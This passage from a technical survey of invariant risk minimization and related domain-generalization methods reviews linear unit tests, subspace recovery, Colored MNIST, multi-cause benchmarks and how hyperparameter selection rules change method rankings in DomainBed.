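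Training was unstable, though, and IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution without careful tuning of the penalty and learning rate. The theorem is about the exact constraint, so a practical method can also fail above the threshold. It also covers only linear representations, and the paper's nonlinear result is much less favourable to IRM.

### Scores with three environments

The table gives the share of wrong labels on the shuffled test sets.

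| Method | 3, E0 | 3, E1 | 3, E2 | 3s, E0 | 3s, E1 | 3s, E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND-mask | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| ERM | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| IGA | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| IRMv1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Oracle | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Most methods did hardly better than guessing, as expected below the threshold. AND-mask did better on Example 3, but its error varied a lot over the 50 repetitions, averaging 0.35 with a spread of 0.22. A method that solved the problem about 30% of the time and guessed otherwise would have about the same average and spread.

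AND-mask can produce such a pattern because it compares gradient signs. While the spurious weights are zero, the sign of each one's gradient depends on the corresponding entry of μ. If AND-mask requires all three environments to agree, it updates a spurious weight only when the three signs match, which happens a quarter of the time. All five spurious weights therefore stay at zero in (3/4)⁵ = 24% of draws. AND-mask succeeds in those draws because each coordinate is purely invariant or purely spurious, so its score partly reflects a choice of axes that favors the method.

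### Adding environments

When Aubin and colleagues increased the number of environments from two to ten, IRMv1 and AND-mask came close to the Oracle on Example 3 at about six environments. They explain this by the counting argument, which fits IRMv1, but AND-mask probably improved for a different reason. Neither restriction applies to ERM. The table shows how often random draws of μ favour each method. The percentages are calculated from the paper's equations and do not appear in the paper itself.

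| Environments | An equal-margin shortcut beats the invariant rule | Some shortcut leans the right way in every environment | No single spurious feature has the same sign in every environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | 100% | 3% |
| 3 | 99% | 100% | 24% |
| 4 | 90% | 100% | 51% |
| 5 | 62% | 100% | 72% |
| 6 | 0% | 97% | 85% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% | 99% |

The second column compares training errors for rules that use only one kind of feature. This comparison is relevant to IRM, which can use a shortcut only if its margin is equal in every environment. Even where that shortcut is weaker than the invariant rule, IRM can still lower its training error with five environments by combining the two. The third column is relevant to ERM, which can use shortcuts with unequal margins and can often keep one well past six environments. The last column gives the probability that AND-mask, with full agreement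 required, never starts to use a spurious feature, which also happens to be high at around six environments.

This also explains why AND-mask collapses on Example 3s. After the rotation, each coordinate contains some of the invariant signal, but the spurious part is about ten times larger and determines the gradient's sign. The signs almost never agree across all ten environments, so a mask that requires full agreement blocks nearly every update.

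Describing IRMv1 as "close to the Oracle" with six environments may be generous. In Ahuja and colleagues' comparison, its error was 0.14 with a spread of 0.18, which suggests that most repetitions succeeded and some failed badly. One possible reason is that the sixth environment's average can fall close to the plane or hyperplane that passes through the other five. A shortcut then nearly satisfies all six equations, so the penalty for it is nearly the same as for the invariant predictor.

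With the number of environments fixed at three, adding spurious features makes every method perform worse, as the counting argument predicts.

### Finding the shortcut from class averages

Invariant-feature subspace recovery (ISR), the method of Wang and colleagues, avoids IRM's non-convex search by calculating which directions change between environments and removing them. The version called ISR-Mean uses the averages of one class:

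1. In each environment, average the inputs of all examples in that class.
2. Subtract the overall mean of these averages. The invariant part is the same in every environment, so it cancels.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of points varies. The directions with variation are spurious.
4. Project the data onto the directions without variation and train an ordinary classifier there.

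Adding an invariant feature that averages 0.1 to the earlier case with two spurious features gives class averages of (0.1, 3, 1), (0.1, 1, 2) and (0.1, −1, 1) in the three environments. The second and third differ from the first by (0, −2, 1) and (0, −4, 0), and the only direction perpendicular to both differences is (1, 0, 0), the invariant feature. With only the first two environments, the class average along (0, 1, 2) also stays constant. This direction is the earlier shortcut (0.2, 0.4) with its weights multiplied by 5.

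ISR-Mean therefore needs d_s + 1 environments, the same number as IRM. Its advantage is that every step has a single solution that standard algorithms find reliably. It also works on scrambled data, because a linear mixture doesn't create differences in the invariant part.

However, ISR-Mean takes the number of invariant directions as an input. On the unit tests it is told that this number is five, while ERM and IRMv1 are not. With enough environments and data, one could infer the number from the principal components, because the variation drops to nearly zero after the spurious directions. The real datasets that Wang and colleagues use have only two environments each. ISR-Mean can find only one spurious direction from two environments, so they assume there is only one.

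### Finding the shortcut from variances

ISR-Cov compares covariance matrices, which record how much the features vary and how they vary together:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of one class in each environment.
2. Choose two environments whose matrices differ, and subtract one from the other.
3. Keep the directions in which the difference is zero, and train an ordinary classifier on them.

If the invariant features have a variance of 0.01 in both environments and the spurious ones have 0.01 in one and 0.04 in the other, the difference in variance between environments is 0 for the invariant features and 0.03 for the spurious ones. Two environments are enough to tell them apart, however many spurious features there are. When the spurious features' variances are close, sampling noise can hide the difference, so the version used in the experiments combines the results from several pairs of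 environments.

Example 3 has no such difference because its noise is the same for all features in all environments. Wang and colleagues therefore made two variants, Examples 3′ and 3s′, in which each environment's spurious noise has a standard deviation between 0.1 and 0.3. This change provides the signal ISR-Cov relies on, so success on the variants is stronger evidence for the theorem than for how well the method would perform elsewhere.

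The variants are still informative about IRM. With five environments or fewer, a shortcut can satisfy IRM's constraint even when its variance differs between environments, as long as its class average is proportional to its variance. The best multiplier for the shortcut is then the same in every environment, although the shortcut's distribution is different. ISR-Cov can use this difference, which IRM's constraint does not measure.

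### How ISR scored

Wang and colleagues report their results as curves for two to ten environments. The table gives the number of environments at which each version matched the Oracle.

| Problem | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|
| Examples 2 and 2s | A small number | 2 |
| Examples 3 and 3s | 6 | Not suited to the problem |
| Examples 3′ and 3s′ | About 6 | 2 |

On Examples 3 and 3s, IRMv1 and the other methods needed more environments than ISR-Mean to match the Oracle.

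ISR-Mean's quick success on Example 2, which also has five spurious features, probably doesn't contradict the theory, because the five background features move together. When the match rate changes from 95% to 97%, a cow's average background value changes from 0.90 to 0.94 in all five features at once. All the useful information about the background therefore lies in one direction, which two environments can reveal.

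The comparison on Example 2 has a small flaw. Wang and colleagues describe the animal features as having a scale of 0.02, twice the original value, but take the competing methods' scores from the original experiments. If their code also used the larger scale, the task was somewhat easier for ISR than for the competing methods.

### More classes and other data

The need for d_s + 1 environments arises partly because the averages of the two classes are mirror images, so the second class adds no new equations. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) drops this symmetry assumption and uses every class. With k classes, each extra environment supplies up to k new directions, so d_s/k + 1 environments are enough, with the fraction rounded up. For five spurious features, this means four environments with two asymmetric classes, three with three classes and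 two with five.

On a version of Example 3s with two to seven classes, the method matched the Oracle at roughly the predicted numbers of environments. With more than five classes and fewer than five environments, ERM and ISR-Mean, which used only one class, had higher errors.

The 2023 paper also includes a regression version of its method, which needs d_s + 1 environments. On a new linear problem, it matched the Oracle's performance with about that many. The regression version could not solve Example 1 because every input there averages zero in every environment, so there are no differences between averages to find.

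Wang and colleagues also applied ISR to neural networks by replacing only the last layer of a trained model. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, contains images of water birds and land birds against water or land backgrounds, and the score is the accuracy on the worst of the four combinations. For a network trained with ERM, the 2022 paper reports that this accuracy rose from 62.9% to 76.1% with ISR-Mean and 82.5% with ISR-Cov. For a network already trained to do well on its worst group, it barely changed, from 90.8% to 90.4% with ISR-Mean and 91.0% with ISR-Cov.

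The environments in that experiment are the two backgrounds, so the environment labels directly identify the shortcut. In the unit tests, a method has to infer which features are spurious from how they change across environments.

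## Nonlinear tests with a planted shortcut

Many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function. No formula gives the function that training will reach, because it depends on the architecture, the starting point and the length of training. Testers therefore plant a shortcut that they control and see how changing it affects the network's predictions, rather than comparing the weights with a known answer as they do in the unit tests.

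A flexible network also has more ways to satisfy an invariance penalty without learning anything invariant. The simplest, which also works in linear classification, is to fit the training data perfectly and with high confidence. V-REx and IRMv1 then have nothing to penalize, whichever features the network uses.

### Spirals with a simpler shortcut

The spiral problem of Parascandolo and colleagues allows this kind of perfect fit. Two of the inputs place each example on one of two interlocking spirals, and the spiral determines the class in every environment. The other inputs contain a shortcut that separates the classes with a much simpler boundary, but this boundary differs between environments. A network can classify all the pooled training data by learning every environment's shortcut, but it then fails on the test data, where the shortcuts are random.

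By the end of training, a network that uses the spirals and one that uses the shortcuts can both have almost no error and almost no penalty, so a penalty can make a difference only before then. AND-mask is designed to act at that earlier stage by blocking updates that conflict across environments. Parascandolo and colleagues report that networks trained with AND-mask learned the spirals, while networks trained the ordinary way learned the shortcuts.

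The problem tests only whether a method can learn a complicated rule that all environments share when simpler rules fit equally well. Using the spirals doesn't reduce the network's training accuracy here, so a method could pass and still fail when the shared rule is less accurate than the shortcut. The spirals are also in two inputs separate from the shortcuts. AND-mask may not do as well if a rotation mixed them, since its performance collapsed on the scrambled copy of Example 3.

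### Colored MNIST

In Colored MNIST, the shared rule is less accurate than the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues made it from the MNIST handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other.
2. Flip the label of a random 25% of the images. The result is the final label.
3. Colour each image red or green to match its final label, but use the wrong colour for 10% of the images in one training environment, 20% in the other and 90% in the test environment.

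Because of the second step, a model that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75% of the time on average in any environment. A model that uses only the colour is right 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, and 10% of the time in the test environment.

Without the flipped labels, shape would predict the label perfectly and ERM would be less likely to use colour. *Understanding Domain Generalization* acknowledges that so much label noise can seem unrealistic, but argues that it can stand for information missing from the input.

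The table gives the original accuracies from 2019, with two calculated rows for comparison.

| Model | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Colour only (calculated) | 85% | 10% |
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Shape only, at its best (calculated) | 75% | 75% |

ERM relied almost entirely on colour. IRMv1 mostly avoided it, though Arjovsky and colleagues used test results to help choose its settings. IRMv1's test accuracy was about 6 points below the greyscale model's. Its training accuracy was already nearly 3 points lower, so it had also learned the shapes less well. The rest of the gap comes from its larger drop in accuracy between training and test, which suggests that it still used colour to some extent.

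A high test score alone does not prove that a model ignores colour. A model that predicts the opposite of what the colour suggests would score 90% in the test, well above the best score possible from shape alone. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) warns that an unsuitable measure can give a false sense of invariance, and proposes testing in a range of environments. For Colored MNIST, this means varying the share of wrongly coloured images and checking whether accuracy stays the same.

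Colored MNIST isolates the choice between digit shape, a weaker but stable predictor of the label, and colour, a stronger but unstable one. The test set contains the same colours and digit-colour combinations as the training set, in different proportions. Passing the test therefore doesn't show how the network would classify a digit in a new colour, such as blue.

### A penalty of zero without invariance

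*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two bits, which makes it possible to calculate what IRMv1 should learn. The label Y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The shape X1 equals Y except in a share α of examples, and the colour X2 equals Y except in a share β. Only β differs between environments. The error is half the squared difference between the output and Y.

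With the original values, α = 0.25 and β = 0.1 and 0.2, IRMv1 selects the shape model, as full IRM does, in the limit of a very large penalty weight λ. A model that outputs 0.7 for one colour and −0.7 for the other has a total penalty of 0.0098, and its total error is 0.24 lower than that of the best shape model. The shape model therefore scores better than this colour model only when λ is above about 24.

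This changes when shape is more reliable. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2 and 0.25, the strong-penalty limit of IRMv1 selects a model that still uses colour. The table shows its output for examples with X1 = +1, next to the true average of Y. For X1 = −1, all signs reverse.

| Colour | Model's output | Average of Y at β = 0.2 | Average of Y at β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with shape | 0.956 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
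| Disagrees with shape | 0.294 | 0.385 | 0.500 |

The outputs are too high when colour and shape agree and too low when they disagree. IRMv1's penalty measures only whether multiplying all the outputs by the same number would reduce the error. A larger multiplier would increase the error when colour and shape agree and reduce it when they disagree. These effects cancel in both environments, so the penalty is zero.

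Full IRM rules out this model. It allows the classifier to be any function of the features, so the classifier can correct each output separately. When the model outputs 0.294, the best corrected value is 0.385 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, so no single classifier is optimal in both.

IRMv1 prefers this model because its errors in training add up to 0.32, compared with 0.36 for the shape model. At β = 0.9, the order reverses:

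| Model | Error at β = 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.30 |
| IRMv1 with a very strong penalty | 0.38 |
| Always zero | 0.50 |

(Kamath and colleagues report 0.28 for ERM, but the outputs they list give 0.30.) A stronger penalty makes things worse here because, as λ grows, the solution moves smoothly from the ERM model to this one and relies increasingly on colour.

Adding more environments doesn't solve the problem either. For any fixed model, the gradient that IRMv1 squares is linear in β, so if it is zero at two values of β, it is zero at all of them. The penalty is therefore zero even at β = 0.9, where the model does so badly.

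The original version of Colored MNIST can't reveal this failure. Solving the equations for squared error shows that these false solutions exist only when α is below about 0.146, at least among models that treat the two classes symmetrically. At α = 0.25, the only solutions are the shape model and the one that always outputs zero. So a method could pass the original test with a penalty that would fail if the labels were less noisy.

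Accuracy doesn't show it either. In the worked case, ERM, IRMv1 and the shape model all predict the same labels and are right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in their confidence, which affects the squared error.

Kamath and colleagues then trained real networks on coloured digits, with 100 random choices of settings. With the original proportions, IRMv1 had a clearly lower test error than ERM. In the failure case, the two did about equally well, although the theory predicts IRMv1 should do worse. The predicted gap became clearer with an architecture that processes the greyscale image and the overall colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit problem. These results support the analysis but also suggest that practical training often does not reach the solution that the equations predict.

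Finite data cause a different problem. In one calculation, α is 0.25 everywhere, β is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and IRMv1's condition, imposed exactly, correctly selects the shape model. Kamath and colleagues then changed all these values by at most 0.005, to imitate sampling error, and the only model that still met the condition was the one that always outputs zero. Such small differences between environments are a problem when λ is very large, but not when it is moderate.

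Huh and Baidya attribute IRMv1's failures to the formulation of IRM itself. They propose a complementary condition that requires the average output for each label to be the same across environments. This condition would reject the false solution in the worked case. When Y is +1, the false solution's average output is 0.70 at β = 0.2 and 0.67 at β = 0.25, while the shape model's is 0.64 in both environments.

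### Unfamiliar values of the shortcut

A nonlinear network can also follow one rule on familiar inputs and another elsewhere. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* proves that this can happen. The setting is the same as in its linear theorem, except that the input can be any function of the features that loses no information. In the simplified version, the noise in every spurious feature has variance 1.

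The proof constructs the misleading model by centering a ball on the average spurious features of each class in each training environment. Together, the balls are large enough to contain almost all the training examples. The model uses only the invariant features for examples inside the balls and all the features, as ERM would, for examples outside them.

Suppose there are 100 spurious features. The noise then typically moves an example about 10 units from its average. With balls of radius 14, the theorem gives these results:

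- Fewer than 4 in a million training examples fall outside the balls.
- The penalty shrinks with the square of that fraction.
- If there are five training environments and the new environment's average is at least 34 units from the centre of every ball, the model matches ERM on at least about 95% of the new examples.
- If the link between the spurious features and the label also reverses strongly enough, the model is wrong on more than 92% of them.

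More training data would hardly help, because the number of examples needed to detect the difference grows exponentially with the number of spurious features. Similar results hold for V-REx and several other methods.

The theorem proves that such a model exists, but not that training finds it. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* argues that training would often lead to it, because ERM's rule has a lower error on the few examples outside the balls. This argument doesn't establish whether gradient descent would learn such a sharp boundary around the training data. The paper also concludes that IRM offers no real advantage over ERM in this setting, because ERM should already do well if the training environments cover all the conditions that matter. That conclusion is too broad for Colored MNIST, where both colours appear in training and ERM still fails because their proportions change.

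For the same reason, no score on Colored MNIST can confirm or refute the theorem. A suitable test would need many spurious features that take values far outside the training range.

### Larger networks

Yoshida and Slavakis also tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST. They were concerned that IRMv1's penalty becomes small when a model fits its training data closely. This concern matters most for overparameterized networks, which have enough parameters to fit almost any data.

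Yoshida and Slavakis's remedy is to extrapolate the penalty as risk extrapolation extrapolates errors. This works for errors because the average error in a mixture of environments is the weighted average of the errors in each. IRMv1's penalty doesn't have this property because it averages the gradient over an environment before squaring it, so Yoshida and Slavakis square the gradient for each example before averaging. Their mm-IRMv1 method minimizes the largest extrapolated penalty, and their v-IRMv1 method adds the variance of the penalties across environments.

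When labels are noisy, the new penalty pushes even an invariant model toward smaller outputs. In the two-bit problem with α = 0.25, the ideal shape model outputs 0.5 or −0.5. Its IRMv1 penalty is zero because the gradients of correctly and incorrectly labelled examples cancel. Squaring each gradient first prevents this cancellation and raises the penalty to 0.19 in every environment.

The table shows accuracy in the Colored MNIST test environment for a small network and for ResNet-18, a standard image network.

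| Method | Small network (0.3 million parameters) | ResNet-18 (11.7 million) |
|---|---|---|
| IRMv1 | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| v-IRMv1 | 65.9% | 68.1% |
| mm-IRMv1 | 67.0% | 66.8% |

ERM scored 30.9% with ResNet-18. In the last 50 passes through the training data, IRMv1's penalty came close to zero, but its test accuracy stayed below that of the new versions. This fits the claim that a small penalty is weak evidence of invariance.

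The evidence that size makes the problem worse is weaker. IRMv1 scored only one point lower with the larger network, less than the spread between runs of the smaller one. All the results are averages of three runs, with settings chosen on data from the test environment. The best result is still about 7 points below the highest accuracy possible from shape alone.

### How much data and variety are needed

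A method may also fail because the training data do not contain enough information, or because no fast algorithm can extract it. *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (2025) proves that finding invariant predictions is computationally hard in general. ICP, for example, takes a lot of computation because it searches through all subsets of the inputs.

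Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) separate the need for enough data from the need for enough computation in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* They construct problems in which a slow exhaustive search finds the invariant direction from a reasonable amount of data, but any fast algorithm that did the same would also solve another problem they assume is hard. The result depends on that assumption and applies only to specially built cases, so it can't explain a poor score on an ordinary benchmark.

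Their second result is about data. Suppose k of the d dimensions are invariant, there are m environments, and γ measures how much the spurious features' relationship to the label changes between them. In a linear Gaussian model, the number of examples needed per environment is proportional to

k(d − k) / (m·γ²).

Halving γ therefore quadruples the data required. Doubling the number of environments halves the data needed from each but leaves the total unchanged, unless the new environments also increase γ. The result assumes that the environments reveal every spurious direction, which takes at least d − k + 1 environments, the same number as in the linear theorem for IRM. Zhou and colleagues' simulations mostly use 20 dimensions, 4 of them invariant, and 4 environments instead of the required 17, so they illustrate the trend but don't meet the theorem's conditions.

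They also trained networks on a version of Colored MNIST. The table gives accuracy in the test environment at γ = 0.4 for two training set sizes.

| Method | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Greyscale images | 82.0% | 93.0% |
| Training that suppresses colour | 74.5% | 91.5% |
| IRM | 72.0% | 91.0% |
| ERM | 69.0% | 90.0% |

Most of these scores are above 75%, so this can't be the original version with 25% label noise, and the scores can't be compared with those from 2019. ERM already does well here. Quadrupling the training data raises its accuracy by 21 points, while switching from ERM to IRM adds 3 points with the small training set and 1 with the large one. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap to the greyscale model may also come from that model's simpler input.

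More varied environments helped both methods. With 2,000 examples, raising γ from 0 to 0.8 increased ERM's accuracy from 82.0% to 92.0% and IRM's from 83.5% to 94.5%. *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction* (Zheng and Teng, 2026) likewise finds that larger differences between training environments can improve even ERM.

At γ = 0, colour relates to the label in the same way in every environment, so comparing environments can't reveal that colour is spurious. IRM still reached 61% accuracy on its worst group of images, against 54% for ERM. That advantage must come from something else, perhaps because the penalty generally restrains the network's outputs. Beating ERM on Colored MNIST therefore doesn't prove that a method has learned from the differences between environments. Repeating the test with identical environments would show how much of the advantage remains.

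### Labels with more than one cause

Colored MNIST has one invariant feature, the digit's shape. When a dataset has several, a method can avoid the shortcut and still fail to learn most of them.

Kamath and colleagues give an example with two features, X1 and X2, that can each be −1, 0 or 1. In every environment, the average label is 0.3·X1 given X1 alone and 0.3·X2 given X2 alone, but the average given both features varies between environments. Full IRM can therefore use either feature but not both, and it picks the one with the lower training error, which is X2 if X2 is rarely 0 in training. In a new environment where X2 is nearly always 0, this predictor is still invariant, but its error is 0.50, the same as that of a model that always outputs zero. Using X1 would give an error of 0.47.

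Networks can also neglect invariant features that are redundant in training. In *DivIL*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained small networks with IRMv1 and V-REx on eight invariant and eight spurious features, and found that the networks responded much less to some invariant features than to others. This is unsurprising, since the least noisy invariant features separate the classes almost perfectly and the others add little. The neglect matters if the features the networks rely on most are missing later. In *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) consider this situation common in practice.

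*IMC* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test for this, with four image datasets and two text datasets. In each dataset, several causes contribute to the label, and the benchmark scores how well a model uses each one. The simplest dataset, Synthetic NLP, consists of texts of five made-up words. Each of its three classes has two lists of words that identify it. A text may contain a word from one list or both, and its other words are neutral. A model that learns only the first list will fail on texts that contain only words from the second.

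The supplement to *IMC* reports accuracy for what appear to be the best-used and worst-used causes. ERM here is the version trained on an adjusted distribution.

| Dataset | ERM, best cause | ERM, worst cause | IRM, best cause | IRM, worst cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PlayingCard-10 | 100.0% | 76.0% | 99.5% | 63.3% |
| OddsEvens | 77.6% | 63.8% | 100.0% | 13.7% |
| CelebA–Jew | 96.0% | 14.5% | 96.3% | 14.2% |
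| COCO–Bag | 97.1% | 21.8% | 97.4% | 31.7% |
| Synthetic NLP | 100.0% | 16.0% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| HateXplain | 92.2% | 20.1% | 88.5% | 23.4% |

On OddsEvens, IRM learns one cause perfectly but makes almost no use of another, which ERM uses much better. IRM still looks clearly successful by the usual measure, accuracy on the worst group, where it scores 78.8% and ERM scores 0%. V-REx shows the same pattern under a second way of choosing models, with 79.0% on the worst group and 11.0% on the worst cause.

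On the other datasets, the invariance penalty doesn't seem to be the main reason for the neglect. ERM and IRM score the same on Synthetic NLP and nearly the same on CelebA–Jew, and IRM uses the worst cause better than ERM does on COCO–Bag. Once a network has learned one sufficient cause, learning another does little to improve its training objective, with or without a penalty. IMC isolates this failure, but it tests only the causes that its designers labelled.

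## How tuning and model selection change the ranking

The scores of IRMv1, V-REx and AND-mask depend on hyperparameters such as the penalty strength λ or the agreement threshold τ. Researchers usually choose these by training several models and keeping the one with the lowest error on validation data. If the validation data contain the same shortcut as the training data, a model that uses the shortcut will usually have the lowest error. A method can therefore get a bad score even when the search produced a good model, because the selection rule discarded that model.

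### Why ordinary validation favours the shortcut

The linear unit tests have this problem because Aubin and colleagues shuffle the spurious features in the test sets but not in the validation sets.

To see the effect, imagine a search with only two candidates. Someone runs IRMv1 on the three-variable example, with e² = 1 and e² = 4, and tries λ = 0 and λ = 1000. With plenty of data, the average errors over the two environments are:

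| Candidate | Weight on X1 | Weight on X2 | Validation error | Shuffled test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0 (the same as ERM) | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 6.84 |
| λ = 1000 | 0.98 | 0.10 | 2.05 | 2.56 |

Validation selects λ = 0, so a results table would list IRMv1's error as 6.84. Yet the search also produced a model with a test error within 3% of the minimum of 2.5.

This result holds beyond the example. Suppose model A minimizes the training error plus λ times the penalty for a small λ, and model B does so for a larger λ. If A had a higher training error than B, it would need a lower penalty to minimize the total at the small λ. That lower penalty would make an even bigger difference at the larger λ, so A would have a lower total than B there too, which contradicts the assumption that B minimizes it. Training error therefore never falls as λ rises. With unlimited data, validation error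 equals training error, so this rule picks the smallest λ in the search unless there is a tie.

In their work on subspace recovery, Wang and colleagues use a form of IRMv1 whose penalty covers the whole final classifier. They note that it becomes equivalent to full IRM as the penalty weight λ goes to infinity. Ordinary validation, however, favors smaller values of λ.

The argument depends on perfect training and unlimited data. In practice, a penalty can also reduce overfitting and so lower the validation error. The conflict affects only Examples 1 and 3, because the invariant rule in Example 2 already has the lowest validation error.

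IRMv1 still beat ERM on Example 1 under this rule, possibly because even the weakest penalties in the search were fairly strong. If so, choosing the search range was already part of the model selection. Aubin and colleagues give the ranges only in their code.

### Settings that can decide the result

λ is not the only setting that matters. Implementations of IRM and V-REx often start with a weak penalty and raise it sharply after a set number of steps, so that the network first learns features that predict and then drops the ones that vary. According to *SAND-mask*, nobody has a sound way to choose the switching step without representative test data.

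Researchers often reuse settings that worked before. Wang and colleagues run the Colored MNIST experiments in *DivIL* with settings from earlier published code, including a λ of about 91,257 and a switch at step 190. Those settings came from a random search of 50 trials. Reuse saves computation and makes results easier to compare. But if the original search used test results, as Arjovsky and colleagues' search did in 2019, everyone who reuses its settings also benefits from those results.

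AND-mask's accuracy depends on choices that researchers tend to treat as details. *SAND-mask* reports experiments with it on the spiral problem, using the best known settings and 20 random seeds. Accuracy depended heavily on momentum, which carries part of the earlier updates into the next one, and AND-mask failed without it. Accuracy also varied with the starting weights and fell when the spirals were noisier.

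Momentum matters because AND-mask blocks so many updates. If the gradient signs were random and the mask required full agreement, it would block updates to half of the parameters at each step with two environments and 99.8% with ten. Momentum keeps the blocked parameters moving. Two teams could therefore test the same method with different optimizers and reach opposite conclusions.

### Better tuning on the linear suite

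The problem that De Bartolomeis and colleagues solved in 2022 by better tuning alone is probably a version of Example 2, although they don't name it or give scores in their abstract. Example 1 is less likely because IRMv1 and AND-mask were already close to the Oracle on it. Example 3 is less likely because its three default environments don't contain enough information to identify the invariant features.

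Example 2 is also the problem where better tuning should help most, because its animal features need very large weights. Raising Adam's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.01 would let each weight move by about 100 in 10,000 steps, instead of about 10.

De Bartolomeis and colleagues claim that AND-mask does best on the revised suite, but only among the algorithms they evaluated and with the best settings their own search found. This limit is sensible because their paper shows that a better search can change a ranking. Orvieto and Parascandolo, two of AND-mask's inventors, probably also knew how to tune it better than its rivals. Results on an image classification task with added spurious correlations supported the team's findings.

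### DomainBed's three selection rules

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both helped invent IRM, built DomainBed, software that trains different methods on seven image datasets under the same conditions. It holds out one environment of a dataset, trains on the rest, and repeats this for each environment.

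For each method and test environment, DomainBed tries 20 random settings and then applies three selection rules:

- **Training-environment validation** holds back 20% of the data from each training environment and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. This assumes that the test data resemble the training data.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains on all but one of the training environments, measures accuracy on the one left out, and averages over every choice of that environment. It then retrains the best setting on all of them. This assumes that the training and test environments come from a common distribution of environments.
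- **Test-environment validation** picks the model with the highest accuracy on held-back data from the test environment. It checks each setting only once, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call this "oracle" selection, but it has nothing to do with the Oracle model in the unit tests.

The 2020 version compared nine methods and required training 45,900 networks. For the conference version, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) compared 14 methods and trained 58,000 networks. They ran the whole study three times, with new settings, starting weights and data splits each time. The table gives average accuracy over the seven datasets in the 2021 version. CORAL matches the mean and covariance of a network's features across environments.

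| Selection data | ERM | IRM | V-REx | CORAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 66.6% | 65.4% | 65.6% | 67.5% |
| Left-out training environments | 63.2% | 62.0% | 60.6% | 65.0% |
| Test environment | 68.7% | 66.9% | 68.2% | 69.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that no method beat ERM by more than one point under any selection rule, but in their results CORAL leads by 1.8 points under leave-one-environment-out validation. They found none of the improvements over ERM statistically significant. Changing the selection rule moves ERM's average by up to 5.5 points, which is more than any method's lead over ERM under a single rule.

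Many methods match ERM because most have settings under which they behave like ERM, such as a penalty strength close to zero. Validation on the training environments tends to pick those settings when the shortcut helps prediction there. A tie with ERM under this selection rule is therefore weak evidence about what a strong penalty would do.

ERM also averaged 81.9% accuracy across four datasets, slightly above the 81.6% average of the best previously published result for each dataset. Some of those earlier results used a smaller network. In a separate comparison on five datasets, the larger network alone raised ERM's accuracy by 3.7 points. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz accept that some of the rival methods might outperform ERM if they were better implemented.

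### Whether 20 trials are enough

To check whether a larger search budget would matter, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reran ERM with 100 trials on PACS, a dataset of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. Accuracy fell from 85.5% to 85.2% with training-environment validation and rose from 86.7% to 88.0% with test-environment validation. They judged that more trials made no significant difference, but the 1.3-point gain with test-environment validation is larger than the one-point margin in their main conclusion.

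The check also covers only ERM, which has fewer settings than IRM. Giving every method the same number of trials does not guarantee that they are all tuned equally well. DomainBed samples IRM's λ between 0.1 and 100,000 and its switching step between 1 and 10,000, both on a logarithmic scale. Suppose IRM needed a λ above 1,000 and a switch between steps 100 and 1,000. Only one draw in twelve would qualify, and about 18% of 20-trial searches would find no suitable combination.

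### Colored MNIST under each rule

DomainBed tests on each of the three Colored MNIST environments in turn. The table shows the average accuracy over all three and the accuracy on the reversed environment alone, where 90% of the images have the wrong colour.

| Selection data | ERM, average | IRM, average | ERM, reversed colour | IRM, reversed colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training environments | 51.5% | 52.0% | 10.0% | 10.2% |
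| Left-out training environments | 36.7% | 40.3% | 10.0% | 23.1% |
| Test environment | 57.8% | 67.7% | 28.7% | 58.5% |

The averages hide the most important result, because only the reversed environment tests whether a method can resist a shortcut that works throughout training. When either of the other two environments is used for testing, the reversed one is in the training data. Pooling it with an ordinary environment leaves almost no overall link between colour and label, so ERM learns the digit's shape. With training-environment validation, it scores 72% to 73%, close to the 75% limit for predicting from shape alone.

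There, both methods scored almost exactly the same under training-environment validation as a model that uses only colour. Test-environment validation selected IRM models from the same searches that scored 58.5%. IRM therefore scored poorly under training-environment validation largely because that rule did not select the better models the searches had produced.

Leave-one-environment-out validation can't work well here. With only two training environments, each model trains on just one. IRMv1's penalty is then zero for the ERM solution, so with perfect training every λ would give the same model. The colour rule also works in the environment left out, so a model that relies on colour still scores well in validation. IRM's 23.1% has a standard error of 10.7 points over three repetitions, so one lucky run may explain most of its lead over ERM.

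This rule fails differently when the reversed environment is one of the two used for training. A network that learns colour from one environment is right only 10% to 20% of the time in the other, while guessing gives about 50%. ERM's test accuracy in these two cases was 50.0% and 50.1%, which suggests that the rule selected settings under which the network learned almost nothing.

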